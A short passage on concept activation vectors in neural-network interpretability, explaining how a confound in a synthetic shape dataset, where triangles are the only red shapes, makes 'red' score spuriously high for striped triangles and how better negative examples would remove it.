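Even a coherent baseline can miss a feature that always accompanies the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of their synthetic dataset in which triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" then scored high for the class "striped triangles", although colour was irrelevant to the class. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably didn't rely on red. The images for "red" contained only triangles, while the random negatives contained all shapes, so the CAV also pointed towards triangles. Using other colours as baselines would not have revealed this, because they appeared on every shape. Using triangles in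 other colours as the negatives would have removed the difference in shape.
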